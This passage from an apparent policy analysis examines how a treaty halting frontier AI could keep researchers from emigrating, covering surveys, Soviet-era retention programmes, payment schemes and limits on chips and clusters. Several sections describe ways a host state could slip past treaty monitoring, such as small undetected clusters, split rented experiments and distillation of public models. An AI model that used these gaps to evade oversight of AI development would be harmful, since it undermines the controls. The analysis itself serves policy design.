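Surveys give a rough idea of how much weight researchers put on each term. In autumn 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues asked researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences what would matter if they considered working or studying in another country (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021). Of the 524 who completed the survey, 91 per cent chose professional opportunities and environment, 79 per cent lifestyle and culture, 66 per cent the political climate, and 60 per cent personal relations in the destination. Ease of immigration or incentives mattered to 47 per cent, and immigration difficulties where they lived to 24 per cent.

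The most popular answer combines pay with colleagues, equipment and interesting problems, so it cannot separate W from R. Two surveys from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separate them slightly better. In *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, PhD students and graduates from leading American programmes rated what made a job attractive. Zwetsloot and colleagues' summary of the results lists growth opportunities, colleagues, research interests, technical challenges and location among the factors most often called extremely important, but does not mention pay. In *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) asked why some of these graduates had left the United States. Job opportunities were highly relevant for 58 per cent of those who left, family and friends for 57 per cent, and the American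 immigration system for 33 per cent.

If these answers are a fair guide, the research itself matters a great deal to researchers, and the agreement would first lower R_h by banning the work that frontier researchers like best. Retention payments would have to make up for that loss before they could make staying more attractive than it was before the agreement. But M looks substantial, because culture, politics and personal ties all count against moving to an unfamiliar country, even one that does excellent science. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of *Nature* readers in which more than 60 per cent expected China to have the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 per cent said they would relocate there.

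All this evidence is old, and the AI surveys predate the present scale of frontier training. Only 17 per cent of the people Zwetsloot and colleagues contacted completed their survey. Only 21 respondents lived in China, which is half of the founding coalition, so the survey is a poor guide to researchers there. No survey has asked researchers how they would respond to a ban on their own field.

People also talk about moving much more than they move. In the 2019 survey, 63 per cent of American residents saw at least one country to which they had a better than one-in-four chance of moving within three years. *Scientific Talent in America*, from the Association of American Universities, cites a *Nature* poll of March 2025 in which more than 75 per cent of about 1,600 researchers were considering leaving the United States. US-based scientists submitted 32 per cent more applications for jobs abroad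 in early 2025 than in the same months of 2024, but an application does not always lead to a move.

### Where researchers have gone

The best test of actual retention is *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. From a sample of 675 researchers with papers at a top AI conference in 2019, they picked out the 100 who had completed their undergraduate degrees in China and then worked at American institutions. Six years later, after visa restrictions, a pandemic and several collapsed espionage prosecutions, 87 were still at American institutions. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries.

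A retention rate of 87 per cent is good for American industry but would be disastrous for a halt, because losing 13 per cent of a pool of 5,000 means losing 650 people. The ten who went to China did well there. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI in 2023, and it has since raised more than a billion dollars. The team credited with its Kimi K2 model is not much larger than the one Luan had in mind. China already had trained people, money and chips, so Yang did not have to bring that team with him.

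If China had signed the agreement, the ten would have moved from one signatory to another and stayed under the agreement's rules. Only the three who went elsewhere resemble the emigrants signatories would fear. Three per cent of 5,000 happens to be 150 people, but three cases are too few to support a rate, and the true figure could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 8 per cent. The three also moved while American employers could still offer frontier research and nobody was trying to stop them.

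According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Fortune (2026) adds that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes a different report, covering only "top AI talent", in which departures had caught up with arrivals. Both accounts may be right, since they cover different groups of people.

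A fall in arrivals does not show that people already in the country are leaving, and Sheehan and Zhuang's results suggest that most stay. The fall still matters to a halt because a signatory's retention payments and exit controls do not cover researchers who never move there. A host state can recruit them without having to draw them away from a signatory. Most would lack frontier experience, but their numbers would grow every year.

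### Leaving from conviction

Money explains only some departures. A researcher might believe that superintelligence would cure diseases and end poverty, and that people will die if it is halted. In the model, this person has a very high R_a. If R_a is 6 instead of 1, leaving yields 7.5. To change the decision, the government would have to raise home pay by more than 6 or raise the chance of punishment above 0.7. Compute denial is better suited to such people because it takes away what they are leaving for. It might still fail to stop them, since they may think that a clever idea will make up for missing chips.

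Other researchers might think superintelligence is dangerous but expect someone to build it anyway, and prefer to be involved. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for competing. The argument would be weaker if the halt looked likely to hold, and stronger if a host state seemed close to success.

Conviction can also keep people at home. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would put a negative value on helping to build it, and many people obey laws without calculating pS. Becker allows for this with a variable for a person's willingness to break the law. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Even if everyone with that view refused to leave,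 a pool of 5,000 would still contain 3,100 possible emigrants, and signatories would have to keep more than 95 per cent of them. The assumption is also generous, because some people who see such a risk build AI anyway. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a developer of frontier models, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

Measures meant to keep researchers at home could give them a reason to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how American investigations affected Chinese-born scientists. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the government had racially profiled them. Under the agreement, officials in the United States would interview researchers, many of them foreign-born. If the interviews felt like accusations, staying would become less attractive, most of all to those with another country to return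 to.

The most committed researchers would probably leave first, and their departure could make others more likely to follow. Researchers care who they work with, so R_a rises as a laboratory abroad fills up. Someone who would never join an empty laboratory there might join one with thirty former colleagues. A signatory therefore has a strong interest in stopping the first few researchers from leaving, even if each would accomplish little alone.

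### Which states could recruit

With the United States and China both inside the agreement, a host state would need money, chips and good living conditions, and would have to be willing to defy both powers. The countries that score best on living conditions are mostly close American partners. Apart from the United States, the most likely destinations in the 2019 survey were the United Kingdom (35 per cent), Canada (28), Switzerland (25) and France (16), measured by the share of respondents living elsewhere who gave themselves a better than one-in-four chance of moving there. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, according to Stanford HAI. Any of these countries would be a dangerous host because M would be low and good colleagues would already be there, so signing them up early would do more to retain researchers than most pay schemes.

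The Gulf states are a more likely source of very high offers. The consultancy BCG (2026) counted nearly 194,000 highly skilled workers moving to the United Arab Emirates and found that Saudi Arabia had the highest retention ratio of any major destination. These figures cover all skilled occupations, and BCG says it is too early to know how conflict in the Middle East will affect them. The Gulf states could raise W_a well above what most governments could match, though their political climate might deter some researchers, since two-thirds of AI researchers said they would consider political climate.

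India would have a different advantage, because many researchers could go there as returning citizens. In the 2019 conference sample, 11 per cent of those at American institutions had done their undergraduate degrees in India. For some of them M could be negative, meaning that they would pay to go home if the work were good enough. In the survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, 53 per cent of respondents who had studied in China saw a real chance of moving there, but few others did, which suggests that such ties can be strong. So far, most of the work has been elsewhere. ThePrint reports that India had the largest net outflow of AI talent of any country in Stanford's 2025 data, more than double Canada's, though the index describes India as changing from a net exporter to a net absorber.

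All these candidates are vulnerable to economic pressure. MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. The coalition could threaten that trade and offer members access to its own computing clusters for permitted uses. A wealthy government would therefore give up both only if it expected a great deal from a secret or openly defiant AI programme. It might do so if it thought superintelligence was near, which would also give it the most reason to outbid everyone else for the people who could build it.

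## Paying researchers to stay

Governments have paid scientists before to keep dangerous expertise at home. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost most of their income. By 1996 the staff of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation", according to a policy memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. Western governments feared that poverty would tempt these scientists to sell their skills abroad. According to the Arms Control Association, the main concern was Iran and North Korea. The governments set up several programmes to pay the scientists for peaceful work, and these are the closest precedent for retention payments to AI researchers.

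### How the science centres worked

The best-known programme was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began work in Moscow in 1994 and had a sister centre in Kiev. The United States shared the cost with other countries. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff 2001), a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, put American appropriations for the two centres at $227 million over about seven years. It put the number of scientists who had worked on Soviet weapons of mass destruction at between 30,000 and 75,000, so the American money came to between $3,000 and $7,600 per scientist over the whole period.

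A grant went through these steps:

1. Weapons scientists wrote a research proposal and sent it to the centre.
2. American agencies reviewed it together. They favoured projects that would reduce the danger to the United States and employ as many senior scientists as possible.
3. Each participant declared whether he or she had weapons experience, and of what kind. The director of the institute certified the declaration, and then the ministry above the institute did the same.
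4. The centre paid the participants, who earned $20 to $22 a day.
5. The centre monitored the work, and auditors examined some of the projects.

By 2001 the United States had funded 590 projects in this way, on subjects such as cancer drugs, environmental clean-up and reactor safety. GAO found that the centres followed their own monitoring rules and corrected the faults that auditors pointed out.

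The certification was the weak step. ISTC officials later told GAO that they could not check anyone's background themselves, and that the Russian government refused to hand over the scientists' résumés. They therefore relied on the institute's word, even though the institute wanted the money. The centre in Kiev did slightly better because it interviewed a sample of participants every year.

As the Russian economy recovered, the US State Department began to "graduate" institutes that could pay regular salaries and attract other funds. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, and the centre later moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan. A programme that pays another country's experts can continue only while that country's government allows it. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would mostly pay their own residents, so they would face this problem only if they also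 paid researchers in poorer signatories.

### Who received the money

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) has the most detailed account of where such payments went. It covers a related programme that the US Department of Energy had run since 1994, with the ISTC as one of its three payment channels. The department reported that it had supplemented the salaries of more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO obtained complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants, of whom 3,472, or 54 per cent, had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. GAO also found that 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons.

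The department put its projects through at least eight stages of review. But months could pass between the proposal and the start of work, and the staff changed in the meantime. The proposal for one project in Russia listed 27 people, but 152 were eventually paid. For a project on straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, the department reviewed 18 people, but 24 received money, and only five of those were on the original list. The reviews also slowed the programme. Scientists told GAO that they regularly waited between three months and a year for payment after finishing the work.

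The 54 per cent may not hold across the whole programme, because GAO picked its projects by judgement and then used those with complete records. Someone who claims no weapons experience may also be hiding it. Officials at one American laboratory defended a project by saying its participants had been told not to discuss their weapons work, but GAO found that nobody had stopped them from declaring it to the payment agency. Officials at Livermore argued more convincingly that younger scientists deserved support because expertise passes from one generation to the next. The history of bomb design supports them on that point, but the department still had no clear policy on whether to pay such people.

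Payment records cannot show how many recipients would have left without the money. GAO's interviews are slightly better evidence. At 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes it visited, officials said that salaries now arrived regularly and that scientists were unlikely to move to countries of concern. Many of the officials worried instead about losing scientists to the United States and Western Europe, and said the American money helped them keep key people. These officials had an interest in praising the programme. If they were right, the payments did keep scientists at home, but mainly ones who would otherwise have gone to countries that the United States had no reason to fear.

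### Whether payments prevented departures

Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists to learn whether grants affected their willingness to work for rogue states. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. In an earlier lecture on the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2004), Ball reported that 12 per cent of scientists who had received a Western grant would consider such a move, against 25 per cent of those who had not.

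If the grants caused the whole difference, they roughly halved the number of willing scientists. But recipients had chosen to apply, and donors had chosen among the applicants. A physicist with friends in Western laboratories, for example, would have found it easier to win a grant and might never have wanted to live in Pyongyang. Comparing recipients with failed applicants, who made up 12 per cent of the sample, would help test for this, but Ball's figure combines failed applicants with the 38 per cent who never applied. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the conference paper that followed the lecture, adds that grants from Russian sources made no difference to willingness. This counts against the idea that good scientists simply win more grants and have less reason to leave, but it doesn't show whether Western grants changed people's attitudes or went to people who already held them.

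The survey also missed the scientists who mattered most, because Russia's nuclear ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. The researchers instead questioned scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own work. Considering a move is also very different from making one, and Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons experts had so far sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen.

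Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, studied what scientists did after receiving money. In 1993 a foundation created by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists doing basic research in the former Soviet Union. Applicants needed three articles in approved journals since 1988. A physicist whose three articles began in 1988 could qualify, but a similar colleague whose first of three appeared in 1987 could not. Chance largely decided which side of this cutoff such scientists fell on, so Ganguli compared the two groups. Some who qualified never applied, so she scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of receiving the grant.

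The money had a large effect on research. Scientists just below the line published an average of 1.7 articles between 1994 and 1997, and the grant added about 1.9. It also raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. The evidence that it reduced emigration is much weaker. Of the scientists just below the line who kept publishing, 10 per cent later moved abroad. Ganguli estimates that the grant cut emigration by 12 percentage points, but this is larger than the 10 per cent rate itself and is not statistically significant. In Moscow the estimated fall was 32 points and statistically significant. That would mean about a third of the Moscow scientists who received a grant because they were above the line would otherwise have left, which is hard to believe. Outside Moscow she found no clear effect. The abstract of the journal version, Ganguli (2017), reports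 the gains in publication and in staying in science but does not mention emigration.

Soros's foundation also gave about 2,000 leading scientists $1,000 each to divide among their research teams. These grants seem to have encouraged emigration, since the team leaders became 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate than similar scientists whose teams received nothing. Ganguli thinks the money kept their research productive, which preserved their chances of getting a job abroad.

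Her comparison deals with the problem of who applies far better than the survey does, but it is likely to miss emigrants who joined secret weapons programmes. She identified emigrants by the foreign addresses on their later articles, and scientists in such programmes would probably have stopped publishing. In her data, they would look the same as people who had left science.

Nobody seems to have kept the records that would settle the matter. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated, and that no one knew how many had gone to countries of concern. As late as 2005, the White House's list of improvements to the science centres programme included a review of whether long-term tracking of participants was feasible. Emigration was also only part of the problem. Parrish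 and Robinson (2000) describe a shift toward training foreign specialists at institutes inside the former Soviet Union, which a count of departures would miss. An AI scheme could avoid some of this ignorance by recording from the first day where each recipient lives and works, which is manageable for 5,000 people.

### What an AI scheme would cost

The Soviet programmes were cheap because the recipients were poor. At $22 a day, 250 days of work cost $5,500. AI researchers are paid far more. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year. Offers of this size went to very few people and are a poor guide to what most technical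 staff earn.

A signatory could pay everyone with relevant experience a moderate amount, or pay a small number of critical people a great deal. Paying $2 million a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would cost $10 billion a year. Paying $50 million a year to each of 150 people, about the number that might be able to start a frontier project, would cost $7.5 billion a year.

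Either sum is far larger than the American contribution to the science centres, which averaged about $32 million a year, but modest compared with what AI companies spend on equipment. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each reported capital spending of more than $10 billion in every quarter of 2025, so a year of the broader scheme would have cost less than a quarter of any one company's annual spending. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, and at that price $10 billion would buy 320,000 chips. After a halt, companies would no longer need to buy chips for ever larger training runs, so governments could ask them to contribute some of the savings.

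Over ten years, the broader scheme would cost $100 billion and the narrower one $75 billion. Emigrants' skills would lose value during a halt, so governments might reduce the payments each year. Cutting them by a fifth annually would lower the broader scheme's ten-year cost to about $45 billion. The table shows how sensitive the yearly cost is to other assumptions.

| Who receives payments | Number | Amount each per year | Yearly cost |
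|---|---|---|---|
| All technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | $2 million | $10 billion |
| The same people, at the raise needed to hold departures to 3 per cent in the invented example | 5,000 | $2.88 million | $14.4 billion |
| Critical people only, all correctly identified | 150 | $50 million | $7.5 billion |
| Critical people, with only 46 per cent of recipients correctly chosen | 325 | $50 million | About $16 billion |

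The error rate in the last row comes from GAO's sample, in which 46 per cent of recipients claimed weapons experience. Frontier researchers may be easier to identify than secret weapons scientists, since many of them put their names on public papers. But the margin is small, because the narrow scheme costs more than the broad one once more than 200 people receive $50 million each.

### Competing with a rich host state

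Funded places at home would make former AI developers more expensive to hire, as MIRI expects, but how much more depends on who gets the money. A signatory has to pay everyone who might leave, while a host state pays only the people it recruits. If all 5,000 receive $2 million a year and the host wants 150 of them, its yearly bill rises by $300 million. The signatory spends $10 billion a year, or about $33 for each extra dollar the host spends.

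The host could also spend $10 billion a year itself, enough to pay each of 150 recruits $67 million, compared with the $2 million they would receive at home. A government willing to defy both the United States and China to get superintelligence would probably be willing to spend more than a few hundred million dollars. Universal payments are therefore a weak defence against a rich and determined host, though they may be enough against a poor one or a company that has to make a profit.

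Large payments to a few critical people do much better by this measure. If the signatory pays exactly the 150 people the host wants, each dollar it spends raises the host's cost by a dollar. A host that wanted only 50 of them would still need $2.5 billion a year to match their pay. The success of these payments depends on finding the right people, and who they are depends on which skills the host lacks.

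Retention payments would also do little to stop someone willing to give an algorithm away for free. The National Academies saw a similar limit in the ISTC, noting that one or two people like the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs could do damage and that the centre could not by itself prevent determined espionage.

### Rewarding threats to leave

If officials paid the most to the researchers who seemed most likely to emigrate, researchers would soon learn to seem that way, for example by collecting foreign offers they didn't intend to accept. Colleagues who had never thought of leaving would see that they were paid less for being loyal. The government might end up with a larger bill and more people in contact with recruiters.

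Soros's foundation avoided this by basing its rule mostly on past work, such as an article published in 1988, which scientists could not add to their record afterward. The rule was also quick to apply, and only four months passed between the announcement and the payments. An AI scheme could similarly pay everyone named on a frontier model's credit list before a fixed date. Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish such lists, could supply theirs in confidence.

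The date would have to fall before governments began to discuss payments seriously, or staff would press for credit on models they had barely worked on. Similarly, Ganguli decided against comparing scientists by the date of their last qualifying article, because some might have rushed work into print once they heard about the grants. A fixed list would still waste money on many people who had never considered leaving and some who had contributed little. Governments would have to accept this waste to avoid giving anyone a reason to threaten to leave. The list would also exclude people who learn the relevant skills later, so officials would need some way to add names without inviting applications.

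### Salaries, deferred pay and shares

A higher salary is the simplest payment, and researchers can see its value at once. But researchers who emigrate keep the salary they have already received, so only future pay gives them a reason to stay. Deferred pay, which researchers lose if they leave before it is due, is a stronger incentive for the same money.

A signatory could pay the same $2 million a year but hold back half of each year's payment for five years. After five years, a researcher who emigrated to a host state would give up about $5 million, and the amount would stay near that level as old payments fell due and new ones replaced them. In the decision rule, this loss works like an addition to the cost of moving. The scheme costs the government no more than the ordinary salary would.

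However, the obstacle to leaving is smallest at the start, when researchers' skills are freshest and retention matters most. A researcher who left after one year would lose only $1 million. A signatory could correct this by promising each researcher $5 million on the first day, payable after five years of permitted work. For 5,000 people, this would total up to $25 billion on top of any salary. A host state could still compensate its recruits for what they lose, as companies often do when they hire from competitors. For 150 recruits, this would be a one-time cost of $750 million.

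Deferred pay is worth little if researchers doubt that it will arrive. A later government might not want to spend $25 billion rewarding the people who built frontier AI, and the yearlong delays in the Energy Department's programme would add to researchers' doubts. Putting the money in a trust that the government cannot empty would help. The terms would also have to let informers keep their deferred pay if they were dismissed. Otherwise, the risk of losing several million dollars would discourage the reports of violations on which the agreement depends. Researchers doing covert work in their home country would still keep their balances unless somebody caught them.

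AI companies already defer some pay by giving staff shares that become theirs over several years, and anyone who resigns loses the rest. A halt could remove much of this incentive to stay just when governments need it. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and shares in companies whose value depends on future frontier models would be especially vulnerable.

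Suppose a researcher has $10 million in unvested shares, and a halt cuts their value by 80 per cent. Resigning would then mean giving up $2 million instead of $10 million. Replacing the lost $8 million for 5,000 such researchers would cost $40 billion, as much as four years of the broader salary scheme. The shares might lose less value, because companies could keep selling permitted services and would save the cost of new training runs. But a host state's laboratory could offer recruits shares in what might become the world's only frontier developer. Signatories could not offer anything comparable, so they would have to pay in cash.

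### Paid leave

Employers in finance often pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for some months, an arrangement known as garden leave. A signatory could do something similar for researchers whose projects the agreement had just prohibited. Six months at the same rate of $2 million a year would cost $5 billion for all 5,000. This would give employers time to create permitted posts and might prevent a rush of departures.

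In an ordinary market, leave before a move to a competitor also protects an employer's secrets, because competitors will have found many of them independently by the time the employee arrives. It would protect them much less under a halt, because secrets would lose their value slowly. A researcher who moved after six months of leave would take nearly as much valuable knowledge as one who moved immediately.

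If leave went on for years, researchers' skills would fade, which would serve the agreement's purpose, but they would have nothing interesting to do. Some would find other careers. Ganguli counts people who abandoned science as a loss, and for Russian science they were, but a former AI researcher who becomes a trader does not undermine a halt. The harder problem is the people who love research too much to change careers. They would be the most bored, and a host state would welcome them.

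### Funded posts in permitted research

Posts in permitted research, such as AI safety or drug discovery, would give these people pay and work they may value, and give the government a natural way to stay in touch with them. Officials can also attach conditions. After 1999 the US Congress barred the Energy Department from supplementing the income of scientists still working on chemical or biological weapons, and from funding any scientist or institute found to have discussed weapons of mass destruction with a country of proliferation concern. A signatory could similarly require recipients to report approaches from foreign recruiters.

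The Soviet experience also shows how such posts can preserve the expertise they are supposed to redirect. Officials at ten institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Of the 2,790 private-sector jobs the Energy Department claimed to have created, 898 were part-time, and some of the people in them may have continued weapons-related research at their old institutes. An AI laboratory with public money for safety research might likewise keep its best specialists in training models together, hire graduates to work beside them and be ready to resume frontier work within weeks. That readiness would be convenient if the halt ended safely, but a serious danger if the signatory withdrew or cheated.

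This problem is worse for safety research than for drug discovery. Safety research appeals to frontier researchers partly because it uses similar skills on similar models, so it would keep those skills in practice. Some of its results could also show how to make models more capable, and the treaty's technical staff would then have to decide whether the project had become restricted. Work further from the frontier carries less of this risk but will persuade fewer people to stay. Ganguli's finding on team grants suggests a similar tradeoff, since scientists whose research did well at home were more likely to find a place abroad.

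Posts still look like a better use of money than pay alone, at least for researchers who care more about their work than their income. The posts would have to come with computing power as well as salaries. Giving 5,000 researchers sixteen H100s each would cost $2.5 billion, and it would scatter 80,000 chips in clusters small enough to escape monitoring. Access to large monitored clusters would be safer and more useful to the researchers, and a host state with few chips of its own could not match it.

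## Denying computing power to researchers who leave

A rich host state can match a salary within days, but building a data centre takes longer. Researchers who work on training methods have to train models to test their ideas, so a laboratory without chips has little to offer them. In the decision rule, compute denial lowers R_a, the value of research abroad, and probably W_a, the pay there. It also limits what researchers can accomplish if they leave anyway, which no retention payment can do.

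### Limits on training, clusters and sales

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below recent near-frontier runs such as the one for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must show its code and data beforehand and may use only methods on an approved list.

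Models that predate the agreement have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released the weights of many of them, so nobody can recall those weights.

The limits on training would be hard to enforce if anyone could own a large cluster, so the agreement also limits unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s. The limit applies to memory as well as computing capacity. Chips that work together over a network count as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings.

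These rules bind only signatories, so the agreement relies on the supply chain to restrain everyone else. Article VI presumes that signatories will refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-signatories, and it requires authorisation for sales of other advanced chips.

Article VI does not stop a laboratory in a non-signatory from renting chips inside a signatory and using them over the internet. Scher and colleagues accept this because inspectors would be monitoring the chips, and they add that signatories could later ban such rentals, along with online access to AI models.

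This may leave a larger gap than they suggest. A foreign laboratory could divide a research programme into experiments below 10^22 FLOP, none of which needs approval. Renting computing power to the laboratory would break Article VIII's ban on assisting prohibited research, but somebody would have to recognise what the experiments were for. The draft's monitoring mainly targets large training runs, and Scher treats monitoring chips for restricted experiments as a separate measure. Refusing to rent to customers in likely host states would be simpler, though it would also cut off many harmless users.

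### How long a training run takes

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format the agreement uses for counting. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At a plausible rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would perform 6.4 × 10^15 a second. They would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

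Scher and colleagues arrive at 7.3 days and two years. They assume that the chips use an 8-bit format, which doubles their top speed, and run at half that speed. Governments should probably plan for the shorter times, since a host state's best engineers would try to achieve them.

The next table uses the slower rate and assumes it holds for larger clusters. The last column is near the top of the range for frontier models in 2025, which used 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP according to Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025).

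| H100s in one cluster | Time for 10^22 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A host state with a thousand chips could therefore complete a banned run in a month. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find and clusters below 100 quite difficult, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A cluster of one or two thousand chips, which is large enough for a banned run, might therefore go undetected.

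### How long the hundredfold margin lasts

If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the hundredfold margin between an unrestricted run and a banned one lasts ln 100 ÷ ln r years. Scher and colleagues' threefold rate gives the earlier figure of 4.2 years.

That rate is rounded from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the original figure as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate the margin would last 4.7 years, with the interval giving a range of 2.5 to 7.9 years.

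Newer estimates use other kinds of evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of reaching a given test score with openly available models, removes the part due to cheaper hardware, and attributes the rest, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers a gain of about 3.5-fold a year from the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

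Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter, Ho raised his best guess to tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly later models match a capability that an earlier model has reached. Its 60-fold estimate is a weighted average across capability levels, and the median is about 16-fold.

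| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing needed | Time until the margin closes |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 4.7 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 3.7 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2-fold to 6-fold | 6.6 to 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| Epoch AI, 80 per cent interval | 2-fold to 50-fold | 6.6 to 1.2 years |
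| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

These figures are all uncertain. Ho says his best guess might change from day to day, and he describes one objection to his 2024 method as potentially devastating. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found reductions between 2-fold and 400-fold a year by comparing individual models directly, but describes that method as quite unreliable. Still, a government that planned on four years might have only two.

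All the rates also come from a period when thousands of people were working on the problem and often publishing what they found. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, work that took 4.2 years would take 42 with a tenth of the effort. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first.

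Retention and compute denial depend on each other here. One per cent of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies is 50 people. If research effort did fall to 1 per cent, another 50 experienced emigrants working full-time could roughly double it. The margin would then run out sooner for everyone, including any group with 16 chips and access to the emigrants' results.

Better algorithms are also only one source of progress. Ho thinks much of the measured progress may come from better training data, including data that other models produce. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. He cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and needed about 3 per cent of the computing. A host state could try the same with models whose weights are already public, without waiting for a better algorithm. Chip controls do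 little to prevent this, which is a reason to take seriously the suggested ban on online access to newer models.

### What researchers can do with a small cluster

A host state that could never complete a frontier run might still discover methods that make such runs unnecessary. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, examined how much computing past discoveries had used. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. For each innovation, he added up the operations in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips where he could.

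Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these innovations, as would a limit on total operations set at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The inventors of the transformer used eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Sixteen H100s could repeat all the training in their paper in under two hours.

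The finding about hardware is probably too pessimistic about a halt, because Barnett could find the speed of the chips for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those, 13 used hardware no faster than 8 H100s, and 15 used hardware no faster than 16, the agreement's limit. But 10 of the 13 innovations without a figure used more than 10^22 FLOP, which suggests their inventors had much larger clusters. Recent work is especially demanding, as seven of the eight innovations from 2024 would have occupied 16 H100s for between about four months and two years.

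Barnett estimates that the number of operations used in such experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s. He also notes that published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at full scale. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that suit small machines. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no computing in total, but most of these are ways to spread training over many chips, which would be of little use to a laboratory with only 16.

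*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how much computing an innovation saves and whether the saving depends on the size of the training run. If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C), where f(C) is the factor saved. An innovation helps small and large laboratories equally if f is constant, but favours whoever has the most chips if f grows with C.

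They first swapped individual components of a small transformer and measured how each change affected the computing needed. Most cut it by less than half. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one.

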